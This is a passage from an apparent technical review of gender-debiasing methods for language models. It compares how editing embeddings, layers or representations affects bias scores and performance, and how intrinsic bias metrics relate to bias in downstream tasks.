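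Fatemi and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with RoBERTa, using the same text with and without freezing. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) describes DAMA, a later method that edits feedforward layers in LLaMA models, and also includes a fine-tuned version of the same model as a control.

A useful control experiment would move each occupation's embedding the same distance in a random direction. If that also doubled the medium model's perplexity, the cause would be the size of the edits, not their effect on gender.

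Liu and colleagues also report only one result for each model and method, with no error margins. DAMP samples its templates at random, and GLUE scores vary from one fine-tuning run to the next. Where the differences are a few answers on StereoSet or a tenth of a point on GLUE, a second run could easily reverse the ranking. Three or more runs per model would show whether the doubling on the medium model is typical.

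All four models also belong to the same family and are old and small by current standards. DAMP might do less harm in newer models that have separate input and output matrices, but Liu and colleagues tested no other architecture.

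## What other debiasing methods cost, by the part of the model they change

Liu and colleagues blame the harm done by earlier debiasing methods on changes to the transformer layers. If they are right, debiasing should damage a model when it changes those layers and not otherwise. Researchers have debiased language models by changing nearly every part of them, so there is enough evidence to check both predictions.

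### The survey behind the reports of damage

Much of the evidence that debiasing harms language models comes from Meade and colleagues, who compared five methods. Two of them continue training the whole model, one on gender-swapped Wikipedia text and the other on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout. INLP and SentenceDebias subtract gender directions from the model's representations. Self-Debias changes only the model's output probabilities. It prompts the model to write discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words this prompt makes more likely when the model generates text without it.

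These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, with the extra bits calculated from the perplexities:

| Method | What it changes | Perplexity | Extra bits per token | StereoSet ss (ideal 50) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.2 | | 62.65 | 73.0 |
| Self-Debias | Output probabilities | 31.9 | 0.08 | 60.84 | |
| Gender-swapped text | All parameters | 35.3 | 0.23 | 64.02 | 74.2 |
| More dropout | All parameters | 37.4 | 0.31 | 63.35 | 73.2 |
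| INLP | Representations | 42.5 | 0.50 | 60.17 | 73.1 |
| SentenceDebias | Representations | 65.5 | 1.12 | 56.05 | 72.6 |

INLP and SentenceDebias did the most damage, and neither changes a single parameter in the transformer layers. Both estimate their gender directions from the last hidden state, the list of numbers h that the output matrix turns into word scores. Subtracting a direction b of length one at that point replaces h with

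h − (h · b) b,

which lowers the score of each word w by (h · b)(b · u_w), where u_w is the word's row in the output matrix. The subtraction applies to every position in every text, including a text about geology. Freezing the layers gives no protection, because the damage happens after they have finished.

Retraining every parameter did less damage, but it didn't reduce bias on StereoSet. Both retrained models scored slightly further from 50 than the original.

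The same kind of training could change every layer of ALBERT, RoBERTa and BERT, but its effects on them were very different. Gender-swapped text lowered ALBERT's language modelling score (lms) from 89.8 to 77.1, but RoBERTa's only from 88.9 to 88.8. ALBERT uses the same parameters in all its layers, so any change to them affects every layer, which may explain the difference. BERT got better at predicting Wikipedia text. Its pseudo-perplexity, the equivalent of perplexity for blank-filling models, fell from 4.47 to 4.10, probably because it had just been trained on more Wikipedia text.

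Scores on downstream tasks, the practical tasks people fine-tune a model for, often changed differently from perplexity. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its GLUE average by only 0.4 points. In BERT, increasing dropout improved pseudo-perplexity to 4.20 but caused the largest GLUE loss of any method, from 77.7 to 76.3.

Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, had reached a similar conclusion about downstream tasks with DialoGPT, a conversational model. *RedditBias* tests for bias and for two dialogue skills, keeping track of what the user wants and writing replies. DialoGPT was biased about religious groups, and some of the four debiasing methods removed this bias while preserving performance on the dialogue tasks.

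### A few new parameters in a frozen model

A fairer test of freezing would train the same model on the same text, with and without it. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, did this with the smallest GPT-2 and gender-swapped Wikipedia sentences. Full fine-tuning updated all 124 million parameters. Their three other methods froze the whole model, embeddings included, and trained only new parameters:

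- Prompt tuning puts 16 trainable vectors in front of every text, as if it began with 16 invented words. This takes 12,288 parameters.
- Prefix tuning gives the attention in every layer 16 extra positions to draw on, which takes 294,912 parameters.
- Adapter tuning inserts a small network after the feedforward part of every layer, with 304,320 parameters in total.

| Method | StereoSet ss | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Perplexity |
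|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65 | 56.87 | 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.88 | 55.88 | 81.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 61.35 | 54.73 | 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 61.30 | 54.12 | 30.6 |
| Adapter tuning | 60.33 | 52.29 | 35.3 |

Full fine-tuning damaged the model by far the most and reduced bias the least. Prompt tuning raised perplexity by only 3%. It is the most similar of the four methods to DAMP because it changes the layers' inputs without changing the layers themselves.

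At first sight this is strong support for freezing the layers. But the text that Xie and Lukasiewicz used for training accounts for most of the damage from full fine-tuning. When they repeated the experiment with other text, the same model with the same unfrozen parameters did much better:

| Text for full fine-tuning | Perplexity | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Single Wikipedia sentences | 80.5 | 1.44 |
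| Wikipedia in stretches of 1,024 tokens | 56.5 | 0.93 |
| OpenWebText in stretches of 1,024 tokens | 38.3 | 0.37 |

Switching to OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training data, removed about three quarters of the damage in bits, though each of these figures comes from a single run. The length of the examples probably matters too, because a model trained only on short texts may get worse at using long ones. The single sentences averaged about 107 tokens, while the perplexity test used stretches of 992.

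Meade and colleagues also retrained all of GPT-2's parameters on gender-swapped Wikipedia text, but their model's perplexity was only 35.3. This is a damage of 0.23 bits, compared with 1.46 bits in Xie and Lukasiewicz's main experiment. Both teams changed the same part of the same model, so the difference must come from how they trained it.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, seems to matter too. When Xie and Lukasiewicz fully fine-tuned GPT-2 to reduce gender bias at a learning rate of 0.00005, perplexity rose by 176%. When they used a tenth of that rate to reduce racial bias, perplexity rose by 28%, from 32.7 to 41.8. The training sentences and the length of the test windows also differed between these experiments, so the learning rate may not fully explain the gap.

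Freezing all of a model's original parameters didn't always preserve its knowledge of facts. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested this with LAMA, which asks a model to complete factual statements, and measured how often the right answer was among its ten best guesses. On the Google-RE part of LAMA, full fine-tuning lowered BERT's score from 28.7% to 21.4%. Prompt tuning, which left every original parameter unchanged, lowered it to 23.2%, a drop about three quarters as large. GPT-2, by contrast, scored higher on three of the four LAMA datasets after full fine-tuning, even though its perplexity had nearly tripled. It may have learned some of these facts from the extra training on Wikipedia.

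### Under 1% of GPT-2

Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, studied how few of GPT-2's existing parameters they could train and still reduce bias. They froze all but selected parts of the smallest GPT-2 model and trained those parts on 3,680 sentences from two bias datasets, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs.

The smallest set was the layer norm parameters, which rescale and shift the numbers that pass between the parts of each layer. There are about 38,000 of them, or 0.03% of the model. The next version added the position embeddings, which brought the total to 0.66%. The paper's "less than 1%" refers to these two versions. The token embeddings were included only together with both other sets, which raised the total to 32%.

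| Parts trained | Share of the model | Gender ss | Gender lms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.67 | 93.28 |
| Layer norms | 0.03% | 60.07 | 92.62 |
| Layer norms and position embeddings | 0.66% | 60.34 | 92.61 |
| The same plus token embeddings | 32% | 64.71 | 91.60 |
| Whole model | 100% | 61.47 | 92.53 |

Each trained row is an average of ten runs. Training the token embeddings as well made the gender score worse than in the original model. This counts against the idea that embeddings are the best place to correct gender bias, but other differences complicate the comparison. Gira and colleagues trained the two small versions for six passes through the text at a learning rate of 0.003, and the version with token embeddings for two passes at 0.0005. They also unfroze the embeddings of the entire vocabulary, whereas DAMP edits only those of occupation words. On StereoSet's profession items,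 the version with token embeddings improved as much as the others, from 63.97 to 61.12.

No run in this experiment trained only the token embeddings, so we can't tell from it how training them would affect a model with frozen layers. The layer norms, though, are part of the transformer layers, and changing them lowered the bias score more than retraining the whole model did and reduced lms by less than a point.

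The lms may not detect every harm to the model. Gira and colleagues published three sample continuations per prompt, and some of those from their debiased models drift towards the subjects of the training sentences. One model continued a sentence about Bibles with text about a white woman in a black veil. A few samples are weak evidence, but it would have been useful to measure perplexity on ordinary text as well.

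### DAMA: removing directions from upper layers

DAMA, the method in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, edits feedforward layers directly, so it is a good test of whether changing those layers must do harm. Its developers first looked for the layers responsible for gender bias in LLaMA, a family of models Meta released in 2023. They ran a prompt about a profession normally, then again with random noise added to the profession's embedding. In further noisy runs, they restored the output of one feedforward layer at one token to its value from the normal run and checked how far the pronoun predictions recovered.

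To separate stereotypes from facts, they fitted the equation

p(he) − p(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b,

where x_s is how strongly people associate the profession with men (from −1 to 1) and x_f is whether the word is male or female by definition. "Lifeguard" has x_s = 0.6 and x_f = 0. In the unedited 7-billion-parameter model, a_s is 0.235 and b is 0.072, so the predicted gap for a lifeguard is 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.21 in favour of "he".

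The tracing pointed to two places: layers 0 to 5 at the profession itself, and layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. The developers chose the upper region because it seemed to carry less factual gender information and more likely to work for professions they hadn't included. DAMA finds the directions in a layer's output that best correlate with gendered pronouns and removes them:

W_new = (I − P) W,

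where W is the layer's output matrix and P projects onto the unwanted directions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DAMA removes 256 directions from each of layers 21 to 29.

| LLaMA size | Stereotype coefficient a_s | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.235 → −0.005 | 26.1 → 28.9 | 69.1 → 68.3 | 42.2 → 41.8 | 57.2 → 56.2 | 30.3 → 30.8 |
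| 13 billion | 0.270 → 0.148 | 19.8 → 21.0 | 70.6 → 70.3 | 44.9 → 44.7 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 43.3 → 43.5 |
| 30 billion | 0.265 → 0.105 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 72.9 → 71.6 | 47.4 → 45.2 | 59.2 → 58.2 | 55.7 → 56.1 |
| 65 billion | 0.249 → 0.185 | 19.5 → 20.1 | 73.9 → 67.7 | 44.5 → 40.5 | 59.6 → 57.2 | not run |

(The ARC and OpenBookQA tests are multiple-choice science questions.)

These scores hardly changed on the two smallest models, though MMLU is weak evidence for the smallest one because guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. The paper's general conclusion that performance does not deteriorate is wrong for the largest model, which lost 6.2 points on ARC-Easy, or about 147 of 2,376 questions, even though its perplexity rose by only 3%. With SentenceDebias, GPT-2's perplexity doubled while its task scores held up, so both kinds of test are needed.

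DAMA also weakened the effect of factual gender on the model's predictions, which these columns don't show. In the smallest LLaMA, the coefficient for factual gender, a_f, fell from 0.320 to 0.038. For a word that is female by definition and has no further stereotype (x_f = −1, x_s = 0), the predicted lead of "she" over "he" shrinks from 0.25 to 0.04. The projection also deletes the directions it targets from a layer's output in every text, along with any other information they carry, although the paper argues that it leaves the layer's other associations alone.

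On the WinoBias pronoun puzzles, DAMA lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.0% to 63.7%. The developers suggest that stereotypes had been helping the model guess correctly. That would explain a loss on sentences that fit the stereotype, but accuracy on the others should then have risen. The published averages and gaps imply that it fell from 53.0% to about 50.4%, and from about 52.7% to 50.9% in the 13-billion-parameter model. It rose in the smallest and largest models. At least in the two middle sizes, DAMA seems to have weakened some real ability to interpret pronouns.

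### LSDM: an edit that protects other text

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same tracing technique but chose a different part of the model to change. They added noise to every word of the prompt in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Restoring either the early feedforward layers at the occupation word or the late attention layers at the last word brought back most of the gap between "he" and "she".

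The early effect is partly built in, as it was in the experiments of Vig and colleagues, because restoring an early layer at "nurse" gives the model the word back. Still, the result led Cai and colleagues to edit the feedforward output matrices in layers 3 to 8. Their method, LSDM, works as follows:

1. The model writes thousands of sentence openings for each of 299 occupations, and the method keeps 20 per occupation, favouring those with an especially large pronoun gap.
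2. For each occupation, the method searches for a feedforward output that would give "he" and "she" equal probability, without changing their combined probability or that of any other word.
3. It changes the matrices so that the occupation's input produces something close to this output.

The third step is a least-squares problem. For a single matrix W, let the columns of E be the inputs for the occupations, V* the desired outputs, and P a large sample of inputs from Wikipedia text. The new matrix Ŵ minimises

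‖ŴE − V*‖² + ‖ŴP − WP‖².

The left-hand term is the remaining error on occupations, and the right-hand one is the disturbance to everything else. The best change to the matrix is

Δ = (V* − WE) Eᵀ (EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹.

For example, suppose every matrix is a single number, with W = 1, E = 1 and a desired output of 0, so that Δ = −1/(1 + P²). If ordinary text uses the same input heavily, say P = 3, then Δ is −0.1 and the occupation's output falls from 1 to 0.9. If ordinary text hardly uses it, say P = 0.1, then Δ is about −0.99 and the edit removes nearly all of the output. A real matrix has thousands of input directions, so the method can make large changes along directions used mainly by occupation words and small changes along the others.

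This is a practical version of the second-order argument for small edits. It uses PPᵀ instead of the Hessian to measure which directions of change harm performance most.

Cai and colleagues tested LSDM on five models and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning that used the same sentences, target probabilities and number of adjustable parameters. The table gives the average gap between "he" and "she" on the professions test, in percentage points, and the average score on seven tests of language, reasoning and common sense, calculated from the published scores.

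| Model | Gap: original / LSDM / fine-tuned | Task average: original / LSDM / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 23.4 / 7.5 / 10.2 | 61.7 / 61.9 / 52.1 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 24.0 / 5.7 / 8.6 | 63.1 / 63.6 / 62.5 |
| Baichuan, 7 billion | 21.1 / 6.4 / 14.8 | 62.4 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 25.5 / 9.8 / 9.9 | 65.4 / 66.5 / 64.7 |
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion | 27.8 / 10.6 / 12.8 | 64.2 / 64.3 / 61.5 |

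LSDM did not lower any model's average score. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that changing the transformer layers degrades a model. The small gains are probably noise, since much of the improvement comes from COPA, where all the scores are whole numbers and one model gained four points.

The paper overstates the bias reduction. It reports an average of 71.4%, but the published gaps work out to about 59% across all five models and three bias tests. Editing also changed the models in ways that the task scores don't capture. In the smaller Llama, the combined probability of "he" and "she" on the professions test fell from 32% to 23%, although the method is meant to leave it unchanged. The original Baichuan models' perplexity was about 20% higher on text written by their edited versions than on their own text.

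LSDM also reduced the gap by about a third for ten occupations that weren't on its list. DAMP couldn't normally do this, because it edits only the tokens of the words on its list. Changing the layers can spread both corrections and mistakes to new words.

### Moving the same edit up the model

Cai and colleagues then applied LSDM to higher layers, which gives an unusually direct test of whether the place of an edit determines its cost. These are the results for the two Llama models:

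| Layers edited | Gap, 7 billion | Task average, 7 billion | Gap, 13 billion | Task average, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 63.1 | 25.5 | 65.4 |
| Layers 3 to 8 | 5.7 | 63.6 | 9.8 | 66.5 |
| Six middle layers | 12.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 65.8 |
| Six top layers | 18.0 | 62.6 | 13.5 | 65.2 |

Which part of the model was edited strongly affected how much bias the edit removed, especially in the smaller model, but every edited model's task performance stayed within about a point of the original's. On Winogender, editing the top layers of the larger model increased the gap from 13.0 to 23.7, though its task average barely changed.

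(GPT-J has a third set of results, but its task scores for the middle layers are identical to those of the unedited model on all seven tests. That looks like a copying error.)

DAMA gave good results on the smallest LLaMA by editing layers 21 to 29, far above the region that worked best for LSDM, so causal tracing doesn't seem to identify one correct place for the edit. The edits also differ in kind, since LSDM rewrites what a layer adds for particular occupations, while DAMA blocks gender information on its way to the output.

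### The methods side by side

The bias columns in this table use different tests, so they are comparable only between rows with the same measure.

| Method | Model | What it changes | Bias | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | GPT-2 small | Representations | ss 62.7 → 56.1 | Perplexity 30.2 → 65.5 |
| Prompt tuning | GPT-2 small | 16 new input vectors | ss 62.7 → 61.3 | Perplexity 29.7 → 30.6 |
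| Adapter tuning | GPT-2 small | New networks in every layer | ss 62.7 → 60.3 | Perplexity 29.7 → 35.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | GPT-2 small | All parameters | ss 62.7 → 61.9 | Perplexity 29.7 → 81.8 |
| Layer norm tuning | GPT-2 small | 0.03% of parameters | ss 62.7 → 60.1 | Gender lms 93.3 → 92.6 |
| DAMA | LLaMA, 7 billion | Upper feedforward layers | ss 71.9 → 69.3 | ARC-Easy 69.1 → 68.3 |
| DAMA | LLaMA, 65 billion | Upper feedforward layers | ss 69.5 → 67.1 | ARC-Easy 73.9 → 67.7 |
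| LSDM | GPT-J | Feedforward layers 3 to 8 | Gap 23.4 → 7.5 | Task average 61.7 → 61.9 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-J | As many parameters as LSDM | Gap 23.4 → 10.2 | Task average 61.7 → 52.1 |

All of these experiments are from before 2025, and most of the models are now old. The more recent evidence is also mixed. In 2025, Shrestha and Srinivasan made small adjustments to the layers of two Llama 3 models without changing their knowledge scores. The same year, Chandna and colleagues disrupted connections inside Llama-2, and its grammar score fell by several points. In *BiasGym* (2025), steering a model did not lower its MMLU score, but removing attention heads lowered it by about 3%. Acmite, a training method from October 2026, changed Phi-4-mini's average score only slightly, from 73.10 to 73.24.

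### Place, size or protection

The part of the model that a method changes doesn't reliably predict how much the method harms the model. SentenceDebias and INLP did serious damage without changing the layers' parameters, and prompt tuning made BERT lose some of its factual knowledge. LSDM changed six layers without measurably lowering task scores. Fatemi and colleagues found that freezing RoBERTa halved the damage, so freezing can help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid damage.

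How far a method moves the model's behaviour explains more of the performance loss than which part of the model it changes or how many parameters it may change. In the DAMA experiments, removing more directions or editing more layers reduced bias further but also raised perplexity. The learning rates Xie and Lukasiewicz used also support this.

Debiasing can harm a model's performance even when it trains few parameters. The DAMA paper compares its method with LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustments to a frozen model's matrices. Training these adjustments to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after biased prompts raised the smallest LLaMA's perplexity from 26.1 to 51.1 and lowered its OpenBookQA score from 57.2 to 45.6.

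The comparison between LSDM and fine-tuning on GPT-J is the best evidence that it helps to include an explicit term protecting the model's behavior on other text. Both methods used the same sentences and target, and could adjust the same number of parameters. Fine-tuning lowered the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 69.1% to 42.9%, while LSDM lowered it to 68.6%. The fine-tuning target included the original probabilities of all the other words, but only at one position in each of 5,980 sentences, so it didn't protect most of what GPT-J could do.

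That comparison is limited because LSDM also solves for its edit in one calculation instead of taking many small training steps, and the two edits may have differed in size. Fine-tuning lowered the smaller Llama's score by only 0.6 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-J, so some models apparently lose little performance from unprotected training.

A protective term can also preserve performance by making an edit ineffective. The DAMA paper reports a test of MEMIT, the fact-editing method from which Cai and colleagues derived LSDM. MEMIT left perplexity at 26.1 but reduced the stereotype coefficient only from 0.235 to 0.209. This test used professions that MEMIT hadn't edited, whereas most of LSDM's success was on professions it had edited.

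The range of text the term covers also matters. Xie and Lukasiewicz kept the ordinary language-modelling loss throughout full fine-tuning, but this preserved the model's ability to predict only text like the training sentences, and perplexity on long articles nearly tripled. LSDM uses a broader sample of text from Wikipedia. DAMA similarly uses general prompts when it chooses its directions, but this does not protect the model during the final projection, which may partly explain why the largest LLaMA lost so much on ARC.

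How much an edit harms task performance seems to depend mostly on how far it changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text, and a term that measures this change directly is the most reliable way to limit the harm. Running LSDM without its second term, on the same layers and with edits of the same length, would test this properly, but Cai and colleagues did not try it.

The same idea could improve DAMP, whose penalty doesn't depend on the direction of an edit. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions of words other than "he" and "she" in ordinary sentences about nurses would let the embedding move further in harmless directions and less in damaging ones.

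## Bias and side effects that the usual tests miss

Keeping performance intact is only worthwhile if the edit also reduces the bias that affects people. The usual tests can overstate that reduction because they often measure almost the same thing the method optimised. They also rarely check whether another bias got worse or whether the model lost gender information it needs.

### Stereotyped neighbours

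The best-known warning comes from research on word embeddings before transformers took over, when each word had one fixed list of numbers that programs could use for any task. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its component along a gender direction:

bias(w) = w · (he − she),

where each word stands for its embedding. Their method, hard debiasing, removes this component from every word that isn't gendered by definition. A later method, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings so that most gender information collects in the last number, which users can then drop.

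Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender bias remained in word embeddings after debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure and clustered their debiased embeddings into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Finally, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours were male-biased words.

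| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | Ordinary GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its male neighbours | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

Guessing would give 50% on the clustering and classifier tests, so most of the gender information was still there.

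For example, suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of −0.2 along the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their dot product by 0.04 to 0.56, and rescaling the vectors to length one gives a similarity of 0.56 / 0.96, or about 0.58. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is almost as close to "receptionist" as before.

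Gonen and Goldberg worry that a later program, such as a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions, could mark down words associated with other "female" words, even if no openly gendered word appears.

The clustering result probably overstates how much stereotype remained, because the most female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which a good embedding should keep together. This problem doesn't affect the figures for professions, and there too the correlation fell only modestly.

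### DAMP's flat line

Liu and colleagues drew the same plot of professions and neighbours for DAMP and got a flat line, a better result than either older method. But they didn't run the clustering or classifier tests, which could still detect gender differences. "Nurse" and "mechanic" might each have equal numbers of male and female neighbours and still differ in ways that a classifier could learn from other occupations.

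Damaging the embeddings would also produce a flat line. If every occupation's embedding were replaced with random numbers, its neighbours would be unrelated to the original bias. To rule out such damage, Liu and colleagues would have to show that the new neighbours still make sense, for example that "nurse" is still close to "hospital".

The plot also covers only the embeddings, and gender information can persist deeper in a model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured this in BERT-type models by testing how much the model's representations of people's biographies help to compress a list of those people's genders. They report the list's coded length without the representations divided by its length with them, so a higher ratio means more gender information. (They print the ratio inverted, but their results fit this reading.) For the last layer of the base BERT model, training with more dropout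 raised the ratio from 23.5 to 24.6, even though the model's icat score on StereoSet improved from 62.0 to 66.5.

In the larger BERT, the figure was 23.1 before debiasing, 20.3 after further training on gender-swapped text, and 12.0 in a version trained on such text from the start. Even at 12.0, encoding a person's gender takes only about 0.08 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Biographies usually contain names and pronouns, so a model that processes them accurately should represent gender. The measure doesn't distinguish this information from stereotyping.

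### From the model to the task

Researchers use "intrinsic bias" for bias in the model itself and "extrinsic bias" for bias in a task that uses the model. The total direct effect (TDE), StereoSet and SEAT all measure intrinsic bias. One extrinsic measure is how many more qualified women than qualified men a hiring system rejects. Reducing intrinsic bias helps people only if extrinsic bias also falls.

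In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used hundreds of models to test whether bias measured in word embeddings correlates with bias in the systems built on them. They both lowered and raised the bias of the embeddings, then built a system on each version for coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) or for detecting hate speech in English or Spanish. They measured bias in the embeddings with WEAT, the word-level test that SEAT is based on.

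They found a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec embeddings, but none with fastText. For English hate speech, the direction of the relationship depended on how they altered the embeddings, and in Spanish no overall correlation was positive. They suspect that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds words from shared pieces, so changing one word affects others. GPT-2's shared tokens create a similar problem for DAMP.

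Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in coreference performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset from the task, a previously strong correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). An intrinsic score therefore seems to predict bias on closely related sentences much better than bias elsewhere.

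*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) compared 28 blank-filling models: seven originals and three debiased versions of each. The table shows the rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between three intrinsic measures, taken before fine-tuning, and gender bias in three tasks.

| Task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting occupations from biographies | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
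| Judging sentence similarity | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

AULA measures the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence, with more weight on the words that get more of its attention. Only the correlations of 0.53 and 0.30 are statistically significant. A τ of 0.53 means the two measures rank a random pair of models the same way about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a τ of zero. The occupation task, which is closest to hiring, had no positive correlation with any of the measures.

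Debiasing generally lowered all three intrinsic scores but increased bias in the biography and inference tasks. Kaneko and colleagues tracked two of the models during fine-tuning and saw bias rise in both the original and debiased versions. Training data can be biased. The data for the inference task, for example, contain 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones, and the labels can carry stereotypes too.

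Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, likewise found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning may not help afterwards, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. But they also found that simply changing how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective, so the original training still matters.

However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that debiasing a model before fine-tuning can reduce bias in later tasks, though Kaneko and colleagues object that this result rests on a single model. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), which compared only five models, also found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. Intrinsic measures can also give conflicting results,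 as they did when Jeoung and Diesner debiased GPT-2.

### Models that people prompt

Most people now give a language model instructions without fine-tuning it, so it has less opportunity to relearn a bias. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model picked that occupation when the sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". They measured this first from the model's raw probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) had found a strong correlation even when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased.

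This contradicts the earlier studies less than it seems to. Kaneko and colleagues asked whether a model with a lower bias score is also less biased in a task. Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether one model leans the same way on each occupation before and after prompting, and they used the same sentences both times. The size of the bias can still change a lot. In the largest Llama model, prompting without examples more than halved the average bias, from 22.0% to 9.9%. (The published results for Mistral with such prompts are identical to those for the smaller Llama in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

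*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found almost no link between the social status that models associate with a surname and the decisions they make. It tested eight recent chat models with Chilean surnames that signal social class. When forced to guess people's status from surnames alone, the models gave elite surnames a probability of high status 6 to 62 percentage points higher than common ones. The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association, the surname's effect on scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

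Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was only 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79 (calculated from the published values). The decisions also hardly varied with the surname, which left little variation for an association score to predict. The result concerns class, not gender, but it is a good reason to test decisions directly.

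### Hiring, translation and advice

The pronoun share measures how a model infers gender from an occupation, whereas in a biased hiring decision the candidate's gender influences the judgement. Liu and colleagues mention Amazon's résumé filter, which the company abandoned because it discriminated against women, but none of their tests involves a résumé.

DAMP freezes the model's layers, which preserves their biases along with their abilities. For example, a model might answer "no" more often to a CV that mentions netball or a career break. If neither the CV nor the instructions name an edited occupation, DAMP doesn't change how the layers process the text, so the odds of "yes" against "no" stay exactly the same. If the prompt does name an edited occupation, the decision could change in either direction, because the loss doesn't compare candidates.

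Pronoun tests can also miss bias in advice. Someone who asks whether to apply for a promotion will usually write "I", not "he" or "she". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds after "the engineer" may still differ in how cautiously it answers a woman and a man.

A translator may have to choose a gender even when the English text has no pronoun, because nouns and articles often show gender in the other language. In German, for example, "the doctor" becomes "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) used 2DAMA, a successor to DAMA, to edit the feedforward layers of ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. Before the edit, the model's scores for translating gender into German differed by 30.5 points between people in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs.

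With English prompts, which ask for a pronoun after an occupation, the edit narrowed this gap only to 28.5. With German translation prompts, the gap fell to 14.4, although another table in the paper gives 22.6 for what seems to be the same edit. In this model, balancing English pronouns did little for German translation and made it worse in one respect, widening the gap between male and female people from 3.7 to 11.1 points.

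### When one bias replaces another

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured side effects on biases that a method wasn't meant to change. They applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters:

- Logit steering subtracts a bias direction from the output of the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching, as they use the term, makes the same subtraction in the last five layers.
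- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.
- BiasEdit changes parameters in the second-to-last layer.

Each of the 160 edits targeted stereotypes about gender, profession, race or religion. Every edited model was then tested on all four kinds of bias in StereoSet, using the icat score. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%), while the scores for the other three biases worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 cases (31.5%). Edits against profession stereotypes even lowered the icat score for professions, by 3.16 points on average.

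A lower icat score can mean more stereotyping or less coherent text, and both occurred, so the 31.5% doesn't measure only increases in bias. The language modelling score (lms), averaged over all methods and targets, fell in seven of the ten models, with larger drops in the smaller ones. Some edits that reduced stereotyping in the targeted category increased it in others. The religion results are the least certain, because that category has only 78 items and one answer moves its score by 1.3 points.

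The methods were also unreliable at reducing the bias they targeted. BiasEdit, which had the advantage of training on StereoSet examples, lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs. Prompt debiasing lowered it in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%, while a random change would lower it about half the time.

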